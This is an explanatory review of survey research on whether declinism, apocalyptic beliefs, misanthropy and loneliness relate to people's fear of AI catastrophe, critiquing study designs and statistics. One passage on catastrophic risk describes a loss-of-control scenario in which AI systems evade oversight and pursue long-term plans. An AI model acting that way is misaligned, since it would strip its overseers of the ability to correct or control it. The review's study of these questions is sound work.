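# Cultural pessimism, anti-humanism and the perception of AI risk: the survey evidence

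## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Cultural pessimism is the belief that one's society or civilisation is getting worse and will continue to. Anti-humanism is the view that human beings are mainly a problem, or that their survival has no special worth. Some writers think that such outlooks, along with loneliness, help to explain why people fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Joel Kotkin, who writes on cities and demography at Chapman University, and Samuel Abrams, a political scientist at Sarah Lawrence College, made this case in a July 2023 essay for RealClearInvestigations. They wrote that people have always predicted apocalypses, but that the alarm over AI is different because it comes when human beings seem to have "lost faith in themselves and connections with humanity in general".

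### The argument and its evidence

Kotkin and Abrams start with Thomas Malthus, the English cleric and economist who warned in 1798 (they give the year as 1789) that overpopulation threatened human prosperity. They grant that Malthus was no enemy of humanity, but argue that the idea that people are the problem persisted after him. Their examples are the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 best-seller *The Population Bomb*, which predicted mass starvation; the Club of Rome's 1972 report, which they read as a programme of austerity; and climate activists who think human extinction might be good for the planet.

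Ties between people have meanwhile weakened. By their figures, single parenthood in the United States rose from 10% in 1960 to over 40%, and one-person households from 8% of the total in 1940 to 28% in 2020. In a survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, 44% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they felt completely alone at least sometimes, compared with 19% of those aged 60 to 70. Finally, in this account, people who have drifted away from family, church and friends turn to AI, which isolates them further, while the people who build it expect most humans to become economically redundant.

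Kotkin and Abrams never quite say that a low opinion of humanity makes a person afraid of AI. They say that the alarm and the loss of faith have arrived together, and they add that AI could amplify the loss of faith, which would make AI the cause and the outlook the effect. Many readers will take away something stronger: that a person's outlook changes how dangerous AI looks to them. That stronger claim is the one a survey could support or undermine. (No survey of attitudes could show that the fear is mistaken. Gloomy people are sometimes right.)

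To test the claim, a researcher has to ask the same people about humanity and about AI. None of the surveys Kotkin and Abrams cite does this, as they describe them. They cite polls on loneliness, assisted suicide, religion, volunteering and the unhappiness of school pupils, but none on AI risk. Their evidence of alarm about AI is a few remarks by public figures such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Gregory Ferenstein's interviews with 147 founders of technology companies come closest to covering both subjects, but the finding Kotkin and Abrams quote is about who will earn future wealth. They concede that researchers have studied these trends "largely in isolation".

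One of their figures, that more than half of the world's young people believe the planet is doomed, is less relevant to their claim than it sounds. It appears to come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, for which Hickman, Marks and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They asked whether climate change made respondents think that "humanity is doomed", a question Ritchie reproduces in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*. According to Psychology for Safe Climate's *Global Survey of Climate Anxiety in Young People*, 56% said yes. In the same questionnaire, 83% agreed that people have failed to take care of the planet, which is at least a judgement on human conduct. But both answers are about the climate, and a person can give them while thinking well of humanity and never having thought about AI.

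Two months before Kotkin and Abrams, Cox (2023) made a similar comparison in *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Us Lonelier?*, setting American loneliness next to a separate Pew Research Center poll in which "lack of human connection" was the third most common reason people gave for being concerned about AI. The poll is evidence that some people expect AI to cause loneliness, but those people may not be lonely themselves. Loneliness and worry about AI can both rise in a country for decades even if lonely people are no more worried than anybody else.

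### Outlooks that are easy to run together

The claim is hard to test partly because Kotkin and Abrams use "anti-humanism" to cover assisted dying, self-love, tiny houses and the toleration of petty crime. No questionnaire could measure a concept that broad. Narrower terms make the claim testable, and the attitudes they describe are less closely related than one might expect.

The measurable core of cultural pessimism is declinism, the belief that conditions, morals or ways of life have deteriorated over time. Researchers can ask about this belief directly in a survey. A declinist may be very fond of human beings and grieve over their decline.

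Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, defines misanthropy as the condemnation of "the moral character of humankind as it has come to be", and argues that it requires neither hatred nor violence. A misanthrope has to think that human failings are found nearly everywhere and are built into ordinary ways of life, rather than confined to a few terrible people. Misanthropes can still love individuals. Jonathan Swift, for example, detested "that animal called man" but loved John, Peter and Thomas. Misanthropes also need not be pessimists. Kidd observes that some look back to a better age, while others think people today fall short of what they might yet become.

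Anti-humanism in the sense used here concerns the worth of human survival. A misanthrope can want people to survive and behave better, whereas an anti-humanist sees no special loss if they disappear. Adam Kirsch, in The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End*, described two groups of thinkers who accept a future without humans. One, which Kirsch calls Anthropocene anti-humanism, grows out of revulsion at the destruction of nature. The other is transhumanism, the hope that technology will turn people into something better or produce minds that succeed them. (Philosophers also use "antihumanism" for the thesis, associated with Michel Foucault, that "man" is a recent and replaceable concept. That thesis implies nothing about extinction.)

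Loneliness is a feeling about one's own life and involves no opinion of humanity. The World Health Organization, in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death*, describes it as the pain of a gap between the social connections people want and those they have, and distinguishes it from social isolation, an objective lack of contact. The rise in one-person households therefore shows that more people live alone, but not how many of them are lonely.

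The other side of the comparison is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Experts define loss of control in several ways. Inside Privacy summarises one definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, perhaps after developing the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Kotkin and Abrams put fears about jobs and creativity in the same opening paragraph as Altman's talk of "existential risk", but a survey respondent who is "worried about AI" may be thinking only of jobs.

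### Four answers a survey can collect

Even when the catastrophe is clearly defined, a survey can ask how likely it is, how bad it would be, how worried the respondent is, or what should be done. People's answers to one of these questions may not match their answers to another.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Which figure better measures American alarm depends on whether alarm means thinking extinction likely or treating AI as a priority, and some of the 6% were presumably thinking about work or schools.

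Pollsters rarely get a clear figure for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called their "p(doom)". In one poll, YouGov found that 51% of Americans thought the end of the human race at least somewhat likely within the next thousand years, and 18% within the next ten. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. These answers rank the causes but don't show how likely respondents think extinction is, because someone who thinks it next to impossible can still answer the question.

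Worry is also a separate measure. When YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology, not specifically AI, would end the human race, 41% were very or somewhat concerned, but only 14% were very concerned. A survey can detect the influence of anti-humanism only if it includes a question about how bad extinction would be. The answer may seem obvious, but this is the question an anti-humanist would answer differently from everyone else.

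### Correlation and "controlling for" another factor

Two measures correlate when people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, or low if the correlation is negative. Suppose a survey of 200 people finds that 100 believe society is in decline. Of these declinists, 50 expect an AI catastrophe, compared with 20 of the other 100 people, so the two beliefs correlate. Now suppose that 100 of the 200 distrust new technology in general, and that 80 of these distrustful people are declinists, compared with 20 of the remaining 100. If 60% of the distrustful and 10% of the rest expect catastrophe, whether or not they are declinists, the totals are still 50 and 20. But within each group, declinists are no more likely than others to expect catastrophe. Comparing people within each group in this way is called "controlling for" distrust of technology. Distrust is a confounder in this example,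 a third factor that influences both belief in decline and the view of AI and so produces the correlation between them.

Researchers usually control for many factors at once with a regression, which estimates how much one answer changes when another rises by a point and the rest stay the same. *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports a survey of 1,040 people in the United Kingdom and 2,195 in Japan that measured trust in AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the British respondents, each extra point of agreement with "I know how AI technology can help me" was associated with 0.232 more points of trust. Adding fear of AI to the regression lowered that figure to 0.154, and adding optimism about AI lowered it to 0.020, which is not statistically different from zero.

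Confidence in using AI may still affect trust. Pickering and colleagues think that confidence makes people optimistic and that optimism makes them trusting. If so, the calculation controlled for a step in the process, optimism, rather than a confounder. Similarly, if believing in cultural decline makes people distrust technology, and that distrust makes them fear AI, then controlling for distrust would hide a real effect of cultural pessimism. The influence might also run the other way, with frightening news about AI making people gloomy about everything else. One survey, taken once, is often not enough to distinguish these explanations.

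### The claim predicts opposite things

Even if a researcher finds people who think little of humanity, it is not obvious what views of AI to expect from them.

People with a low opinion of humanity may expect AI to end in catastrophe because they think greedy and careless people will build dangerous machines and fail to restrain them. This version of the claim is closest to the popular reading of Kotkin and Abrams. It would gain support if the people with the lowest opinion of humanity rated AI catastrophe as most likely, even after the researcher controlled for distrust of technology and for general worry, the tendency to rate many unrelated threats as serious. Asteroids offer a useful check because people don't cause them to strike. Someone whose pessimism is about human beings should be gloomier than average about AI and nuclear war, but not especially gloomy about asteroids. Gloom about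 all three would probably reflect a general pessimism.

They may also expect it and not mind. Kirsch's two groups both imagine worlds from which humans have disappeared, "and rightfully so". A few people go as far as AI successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Survey evidence of this attitude would be an ordinary or high estimate of likelihood combined with a low rating of how bad the outcome would be. A poll that measured only worry would not distinguish people with this attitude from people who think AI is safe.

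The remaining possibility is that they trust machines more than people, and so are less afraid. There is some evidence for this. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar showed 676 Americans social media posts and told them that an AI, a human or both had decided whether to flag each post as harmful. Participants who distrusted other people put more trust in the AI's decisions, apparently because they thought of machines as accurate and unbiased. Pickering and colleagues found the reverse in both countries they studied, where people who trusted others more also trusted AI more, even after controls for age, politics and trust in government. *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* (Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues, 2023) found no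 link in a much smaller sample of 90.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Content moderation is a job that a person or a machine could do, so distrust of people is a reason to prefer the machine. The question "How much do you trust artificial intelligence?" is vaguer, and the answers probably also reflect trust in the companies and governments behind the technology. The British and Japanese surveys are better evidence about the general public because they are larger and nationally representative. But all three studies measured trust in AI, and none included questions about catastrophe. Evidence for the machine-trusting version would have to show that people who distrust others more also think catastrophe less likely, worry less and are more willing to hand decisions to AI.

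The same diagnosis of modern life can lead to either forecast. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, was explaining why transhumanism has become more popular when she told Vox in *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026) that people are lonelier, more tired and less able to trust one another. Kotkin and Abrams say nearly the same thing.

A rival account reverses the claim. A writer in Compact takes Americans' mistrust of AI as proof that they have kept "the spirit of liberty" and sense that AI threatens a free way of life. On that view, the more people value humanity and its freedom, the more they should worry about AI. A sample could easily include both misanthropes who expect the worst of humanity and humanists who dread losing it. Their answers would then partly cancel out, and a correlation near zero would hide two real effects.

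## Expecting the end of the world and believing society is in decline

People who expect the world to end soon and people who think life was better fifty years ago might both be called cultural pessimists, though they may imagine the future very differently. Researchers have studied both beliefs alongside attitudes to AI. In the more ambitious study, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) asked Americans when and how the world would end and who would cause it. They then asked how serious respondents found one of five kinds of global risk, one of which was technological risk, including AI.

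### Five beliefs about the end of the world

Most earlier researchers had asked only whether people thought the end was near. Matthew Billet, who led the study as a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, suspected that this question lumps together people with little in common. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explains that by "the end" some people mean human extinction, some mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia, and others mean the destruction of the planet by a comet or a solar flare.

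To tell these beliefs apart, the team developed a questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, in six pilot studies with 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. It has 25 items, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), and gives each respondent five scores. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* lists them:

- perceived closeness, or how soon the end will come
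- anthropogenic causality, or whether humans will cause it
- theogenic causality, or whether God or other supernatural forces will cause it
- personal control, or how much influence the respondent has over it
- emotional valence, or whether the end will ultimately be good or bad

Human and divine causes have separate scores because a person can believe in both, for example by thinking that God will end the world through a war that people start. Muslims had the highest average on all five scores in the main study, including both scores for causes. StudyFinds also reports that the five beliefs were distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death. This is unsurprising for emotional valence, since people with high scores on it look forward to the end.

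In mid-2025, the researchers surveyed 1,409 American adults with an average age of 50 for the main study. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

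That percentage may not hold for the whole country, because a sample built to include six religious groups can easily overrepresent the small ones. It is also well below the roughly four in ten who told Pew Research Center (2022) that humanity is living in the end times, but Pew asked a different question. A Christian may believe that the end times have begun and still expect them to continue after everyone now alive has died.

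Evangelicals and Muslims were most inclined to expect a divine end to the world, and they tended to see it as a step towards something better. Nonreligious people mostly expected no divine end, saw nothing good in the end of the world and thought it was further off. Yet they agreed about as much as everyone else that humans could cause a global catastrophe.

For these reasons, the scale is a poor measure of lost faith in humanity. An evangelical who welcomes what they believe will follow the end of the world can score high on closeness. Someone who thinks well of people but is aware that they have thousands of nuclear warheads can score high on human causes. Neither score measures the respondent's view of human character or whether they care about human survival. The study therefore covers an outlook on the future that overlaps with cultural pessimism, but it barely addresses misanthropy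 and anti-humanism.

### Who found the risks severe

After asking about the end of the world, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five categories of risk taken from the World Economic Forum. According to DW, economic risks included a debt crisis and the collapse of supply chains, and environmental risks included natural disasters and a failure to limit climate change. Geopolitical risks included nuclear war, societal risks included a pandemic, and technological risks included AI and disinformation.

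Participants said how severe they thought their assigned risk was and how much of its harm they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions to deal with it: spending 10% of American GDP, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

Random assignment makes the five groups alike on average, so if the people who rated technology were more alarmed than those who rated the economy, the difference would come from the risks. Researchers can't randomly assign beliefs about the end of the world, so the study can show that people with certain beliefs are more alarmed, but not that those beliefs caused the alarm.

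Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end of the world was close rated their assigned risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. People who expected humans to cause the end also rated it as more severe, while those who expected God to cause the end gave less support to extreme action. Respondents who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept drastic intervention, according to *Apocalypse now?*, an announcement from UC Irvine, where Billet now works.

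StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. If the first figure is the joint contribution of all five scores, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between the severity ratings and the best prediction from the scale. That is fairly strong for a survey of attitudes, though it leaves 85% of the variation in severity ratings unexplained.

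StudyFinds compares these figures with political conservatism, which explained less than 6%. The comparison is misleading because the 6% is the share of variation in end-of-world beliefs that politics explains. It doesn't measure how well politics predicts alarm about global risks.

The 15% could reflect a third trait that produces both the belief and the alarm. Anxious people, for instance, might expect the end of the world and also rate every danger as severe. The researchers therefore controlled for political conservatism and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. They also checked whether religious fundamentalism or a tendency to believe conspiracy theories could explain the results. StudyFinds also lists cultural worldview, personal experience of the risk and the norms of the respondent's community as competing predictors. End-of-world beliefs still predicted people's responses,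 so the scale is unlikely to be simply an indirect measure of anxiety or political leaning. None of the controls measures distrust of new technology, the most important confounder to rule out in the group that rated technology.

### Why the content of the belief matters

Two people may both expect the world to end within thirty years, one because of a war or an engineered virus and the other because God has fixed the date. A pollster who asks only whether they expect the end in their lifetime will record the same answer from both. They may also agree that AI is dangerous. But the first has an obvious reason to want governments to act, while the second may see prevention as pointless or even presumptuous. In a sample with many people of each kind, their answers about government action could partly cancel out.

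Billet and colleagues found that people who expected the world to end soon gave more support to action that requires sacrifice. This contrasts with an older idea, mentioned in UC Irvine's announcement, that such people have short time horizons and so care less about the future. Billet says they "care deeply". The measure can't quite establish that, because a person could also support martial law out of panic, but the finding does count against the idea that they have given up.

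People who looked forward to the end of the world were more willing to tolerate the risks, as one would expect. But they also gave more support to extreme action against those risks, which is odd if they think the end would be good. The researchers, who call this a puzzle, suspected that these might just be people with extreme opinions, but the result held when they checked for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

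Differences between the three actions may explain part of the puzzle. Overthrowing the social order prevents a catastrophe only if the present order makes one likely, but people who hope a better world will follow this one may want the overthrow for its own sake, whatever the risk. If enough of the support came from such people, the result to explain would be support for revolution rather than for prevention. Separate results for the three actions would settle this, because people who welcome the end have no such reason to want 10% of GDP spent on AI safety or flood defences.

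Billet also suggests that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that others find distressing. This explains the tolerance better than the activism. It fits the first two of five earlier studies in *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), in which participants who firmly believed in an immortal soul showed less resistance than others to an article predicting the end of humanity, presumably because extinction is less threatening to people who expect to survive it.

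In the three later studies, however, believers in the soul became more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end when the experimenters had them think about symbolic immortality, the sense of living on through descendants, work or a community. Symbolic immortality requires somebody to be left to remember you. The experiments tested whether people accept a prediction of the end. Global warming was among their themes, but none of the published results is about AI. The results suggest that two people with the same gloomy expectations can react differently to a forecast of extinction, depending on what they think they would lose.

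Research on religion and climate change has run into the same difficulty. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of climate risk perception, describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed, and cites work with young American evangelicals who could see the apocalypse as renewal instead of destruction. Billet and colleagues' five scores improve on a single question partly because they can separate those evangelicals from people who expect only destruction.

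### How much the study says about AI

If the 1,409 people were divided evenly among the five risks, about 280 would be in the technology group, and about 80 of them would expect the world to end in their lifetime. The paper's abstract and both universities' announcements report findings for the five risks together, with no separate result for technology. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime see "climate change, pandemics or AI as more severe", naming AI as one of several examples of global risks.

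A group of 280 is large enough to detect a moderate relationship. If belief in a near end had a correlation of 0.20 with the severity ratings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.25 in the full sample and from about 0.08 to 0.31 in a group of 280, which still excludes zero. Comparing technology with another category is much harder. With 280 people in each group, the two correlations would have to differ by about 0.17 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. So even a separate analysis might fail to show whether end-of-world beliefs are more strongly related to fear of technology than to fear of a debt crisis, for example. Splitting the groups further by religion would leave fewer than fifty people in each cell.

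The technology group also rated risks other than AI, so someone who called technological risks severe may have been thinking of fake news. Those who were thinking of AI may have had deepfakes or job losses in mind, and they rated how severe the risks were, not how likely a catastrophe was.

The correlation also has a circularity problem. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone by 2040 believes that the end is close and that humans will cause it. They will score high on both parts of the scale and rate technological risk as severe, but only because of what they think about AI. The correlation would be real, but it would not be evidence that an apocalyptic outlook makes people afraid of AI. The same problem applies to people in the environmental group who expect climate change to end the world.

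A follow-up could avoid this problem by asking people how they expect the world to end. If those who expect a nuclear war also rate AI as more severe than average, their ratings must reflect something broader than their opinion of AI. The random assignment already helps a little, because many people who worry mainly about war or the climate will have been asked to rate technology. The number of these people and their answers would be more informative about AI than the result for the whole sample.

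If the belief predicts severity about equally for supply chains, pandemics and AI, the simplest reading is that people who hold it worry more in general, including about AI. The five categories can't be used for the comparison with asteroids, because the closest one, environmental risk, combines natural disasters with the failure to limit climate change.

### Longing for the past and believing in decline

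Kotkin and Abrams describe something closer to declinism than to apocalyptic belief. Survey researchers have often confused declinism with nostalgia, and Dang, Sedikides and colleagues set out to separate the two in *Juxtaposing Nostalgia and Declinism* (2026). They define nostalgia as a sentimental longing for one's own past, such as a graduation or a grandmother's kitchen. Declinism concerns society's past, so a person can miss their school friends without thinking that schools have got worse.

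Dang and colleagues ran five studies with 2,300 participants in China, recruited online and about 30 years old on average. They measured declinism with seven statements, including "We are experiencing a decline in the quality of life" and "Products are getting shoddier and shoddier". Three were optimistic, such as "History involves a steady improvement in human welfare", and were scored in reverse. The researchers dropped the original scale's eighth item, about technological change bringing a brighter future, because they were going to ask about AI and the item would have correlated with those answers almost by definition. They kept "Modern business constantly builds a better tomorrow", which arguably has a milder form of the same problem.

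Nostalgia and declinism were nearly unrelated. On the nostalgia questionnaire the team used most, which asks how often people feel nostalgic and how much they value it, the correlation with declinism was between 0.01 and 0.16. A different questionnaire gave a correlation of 0.41, mainly because of an item about longing "to return to a former time in your life". People who want to go back are often unhappy with their present lives, so pollsters who use a question like that to measure fondness for the past will also be measuring a good deal of declinism.

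In one of the team's studies, 300 people read about four invented AI products, including a music player that chooses songs by detecting the listener's mood, and said how much they supported research on each, including taxpayer-funded research. The correlation between declinism and support was −0.22. In the next study, 500 people answered similar questions about ChatGPT, and the correlation was −0.35. Declinists were also less likely to choose ChatGPT over a person for jobs such as checking the grammar of an academic paper (−0.25). In three further groups of 300 people, the correlations between declinism and support for research on ChatGPT were −0.36, −0.38 and −0.43.

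The results are consistent, and the largest is substantial. But the average declinism score was about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, on the optimistic side of the midpoint. The studies therefore mostly compare people who are optimistic about society with people who are somewhat less optimistic, in a country where living standards have risen enormously within the participants' lifetimes. The results may differ where most people believe society is in decline.

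A larger problem is that supporting AI research doesn't mean someone is unafraid of AI. People who are terrified of AI may want the state to spend far more on studying it, and people who think it harmless may still object to their taxes funding an AI music player. Plenty of people also use ChatGPT every day while thinking that a later system could be disastrous. The correlations show that declinists are less enthusiastic about AI products, but they don't measure how declinism relates to p(doom).

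Nobody seems to have published a correlation between declinism and either fear of AI or a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. One could be in a supplementary table but hard to find, since researchers use many names for the belief that things are getting worse. The ten-country survey in which most young people agreed that humanity is doomed was about the climate, so it doesn't provide this correlation.

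People who believe society is in decline could be either more or less likely than others to expect an AI catastrophe. They might see AI as the next thing to go wrong. But someone who thinks products are getting shoddier has some reason to doubt that today's companies could build a machine capable of ending the human race. That person might dislike AI intensely and still put the chance of catastrophe near zero.

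Better data may come from an Oregon Research Institute project, described in ORI's *The End of the World*, that runs from May 2025 to April 2028. It will use nationally representative surveys to study public views of extinction and of the dangers that might cause it, including AI. The researchers plan to relate these views to cultural and social predictors. Unlike most pollsters, they also allow for the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or in favour of it.

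### An experiment on declinism

The last of Dang and colleagues' five studies is the only one here in which researchers tried to change people's outlook and measure the effect on their view of AI. They randomly assigned 300 people to write about a nostalgic event from their lives, an event that involved decline, or an ordinary event. Everyone then rated the four invented AI products. Average support for research on the products was 4.83 out of 7 in the decline group and 5.14 in the ordinary-event group. The nostalgia group averaged 5.23, which was not significantly different from the ordinary-event group.

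Thinking about decline lowered support for AI research by about a third of a point. The effect was 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.58), so the true effect could be moderate or close to zero. Belief in decline may not have been the cause. Writing about something that got worse is unpleasant, and people in a bad mood may be less supportive of any proposal. A fourth group that wrote about a sad event not involving decline would have helped test this, as would a question about research unrelated to AI.

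Dang and colleagues think that declinism lowers support by making people feel less connected to others, and that people who feel connected are more willing to explore new things, including new technology. In the experiment, participants reported how connected, supported and warm the event made them feel. The decline group averaged 3.34 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the ordinary group, and declinism no longer had a significant effect on support once the researchers controlled for this difference. But feeling warm about an event is close to finding it pleasant, so the results would also fit an effect of mood.

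The surveys support the social explanation less strongly. In the study of four AI products, connectedness accounted for only about a quarter of the relationship between declinism and support. Declinists who felt as connected as everyone else were still less supportive. Dang and colleagues suggest that scepticism about change may explain some of the rest.

Declinists consistently felt less connected to other people. The correlation ranged from −0.24 to −0.55 in the Chinese samples and was −0.29 in a sample of 206 people in the United Kingdom. The British participants answered no questions about AI.

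## Loneliness and fear of AI

Kotkin and Abrams present loneliness as one source of a general loss of faith in humanity. Loneliness might also directly affect what people think of AI, making them more or less afraid of it.

Loneliness could increase fear of AI by making people more alert to threats and slower to trust. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube discussions of intimacy with AI, cites research that defines loneliness as a biological alarm signal warning people that they are short of the social bonds on which safety and survival depend. *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, a Hungarian study of personality and views of AI, suggests that dislike of AI comes partly from a fear of losing attachments and a need for security. It argues that people with this fear find it hard to become attached to something with no body unless they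 have had good experiences with it.

Such experiences might be why loneliness reduces fear in some people. The YouTube analysis also cites evidence that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieves loneliness about as well as talking to a person. People who regularly get comfort from a chatbot may find it hard to see AI as a threat. Distrust of people could also reduce fear of AI. A lonely person who has become suspicious of others might prefer a machine's judgement, as the distrustful participants in Molina and Sundar's experiment did.

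### A survey of loneliness and fear of an AI takeover

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano appear to be the only researchers who have published results on loneliness and fear of an AI takeover in the same people. For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, they surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The participants were 18 to 65 years old, and most were 25 to 44, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned some of them to talk to one of three chatbots (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes before the survey, while the others went straight to the questions.

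Participants completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about how often people feel isolated or short of companionship. Other questionnaires measured self-esteem, sociability, social competence, interest in new technology and five personality traits. The researchers wrote their own items on AI, including "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". Most participants disagreed with both statements.

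Participants who were lonelier or higher in neuroticism had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Those who were more agreeable, more familiar with technology, or higher in self-esteem and social skills had more favourable views. The loneliness result is what one would expect if lonely people are more alert to threats.

The abstract and Hedrih's article give the direction of these relationships but not their size. In a sample of 402, a correlation of about 0.10 is enough to be statistically significant, but it accounts for only 1% of the variation in people's views. The loneliness result could therefore be real and still explain almost nothing about why some people fear AI and others don't.

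Neither account indicates whether loneliness still predicted views of AI once neuroticism, agreeableness and familiarity with technology were in the same regression. Neuroticism matters most here because it overlaps heavily with loneliness. One widely used neuroticism questionnaire includes the item "I rarely feel lonely or blue". Suppose, with invented figures, that fear of AI correlates at 0.15 with loneliness and 0.20 with neuroticism, and that loneliness and neuroticism correlate at 0.50 with each other. In a regression with both, the standardised coefficient is 0.17 for neuroticism but only 0.07 for loneliness, which would not be statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 402.

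Even a regression that includes both loneliness and neuroticism might not show whether loneliness affects fear of AI. Guingrich and Graziano's personality questionnaire has ten items for five traits, so only two measure neuroticism. Two items miss much of how people differ in anxiety, and a longer loneliness questionnaire would pick up some of what they miss. Loneliness could then have a nonzero coefficient even if it had no effect on fear.

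The result also concerns favourable views of AI in general, which depend on hopes as well as fears. Lonely participants may have expected less good from AI, as they might from many other things. Agreement with an item also doesn't show how likely a participant thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who agrees that AI is "very bad" may be thinking only of its use in school essays.

The chatbot conversations could, in principle, show whether an AI's company reassures lonely people. If it does, loneliness should be more weakly related to fear among participants who had just talked to a chatbot. But with about 200 people in each group, the two correlations would have to differ by about 0.20 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The conversations also lasted only ten minutes, so they provided little company.

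The survey is also old. In June 2023, ChatGPT had been public for about seven months, and many participants had probably never heard a serious argument that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. The survey can't show whether temperament matters more now than it did in 2023. It may have mattered more then, because people had less information to go on, or it may matter more now, if anxious or lonely people react more strongly to the news.

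Newer studies have measured loneliness or fear of AI, but not both. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025, who averaged 69.6 on a scale of AI anxiety from 21 to 147. Divorced and widowed people were among the most anxious. Loneliness might explain this, but so might age, since older and retired people were also among the most anxious and widowed people are mostly old. The scale also measures fear of AI-related changes in one's own life, not fear of human extinction.

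*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* examines the view that ChatGPT is a danger to humanity, an outcome closer to catastrophe. Among women, those who were less extraverted were more likely to hold this view. This is weak evidence about loneliness, because introverts may want little company and have as much as they want.

### Feeling closer to people through technology

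*Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues, 2023) has more data, from 8,806 adults surveyed in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The study draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people do well when they meet three psychological needs: autonomy (control over one's own actions), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (caring for and connecting with others).

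The researchers asked only about relatedness gained through technology, so a low score does not necessarily indicate loneliness. One item was "Because of these new technologies, I feel closer to some others". A lonely widow who enjoys video calls with her grandchildren would score high, while someone with a dozen close friends who can't stand phones would score low. In a separate Finnish survey by the same team, relatedness correlated at only −0.04 with neuroticism, and a measure of loneliness would normally have a much stronger correlation.

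Participants also rated four negative statements about AI on a scale from 1 to 7: that it is sinister, that it is dangerous, that thinking about its future uses makes them shiver, and that it "might take control of people". Only the last clearly concerns loss of control. Four more statements covered AI's benefits. The table gives the range of results across the six countries. Each regression figure is the change in rating, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in a need.

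| Need, as met through technology | Correlation with negative attitudes | Regression: negative attitudes | Regression: positive attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.15 to −0.31 | −0.19 to −0.45 | −0.06 to 0.18 |
| Competence | −0.26 to −0.39 | −0.34 to −0.56 | 0.21 to 0.36 |
| Relatedness | −0.14 to −0.23 | −0.45 to −0.58 | 0.51 to 0.82 |

All three needs (autonomy, competence and relatedness) predicted less negative attitudes toward AI in all six countries. Relatedness was by far the best predictor of positive attitudes, while autonomy predicted them only in Finland. Competence had the strongest simple correlation with negative attitudes in every country, but in regressions with controls, relatedness predicted them at least as strongly.

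Controlling for other factors therefore made relatedness look more important. A likely reason is that people who use technology to stay close to others also find that it intrudes on their lives, and these experiences have opposite effects on their view of AI, which partly cancel out until a regression separates them. Controls can also reverse a result. In the Finnish survey, extraverts were more positive about AI than introverts (a correlation of 0.19), but less positive once Bergdahl and colleagues had controlled for the three needs and other factors. Proper controls could therefore strengthen or reverse Guingrich and Graziano's loneliness result, as well as shrink it.

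The six-country survey also asked about happiness, which may be more relevant to Kotkin and Abrams than relatedness is. Happier people were only slightly less negative about AI, with correlations between −0.01 and −0.11. After controls, they were not significantly less negative in any country, and in France they were slightly more negative. If miserable people were generally more afraid of AI, happier people should have been clearly less negative. Lonely people tend to be unhappy, so these results count a little against a large effect of loneliness, at least on attitudes in 2022.

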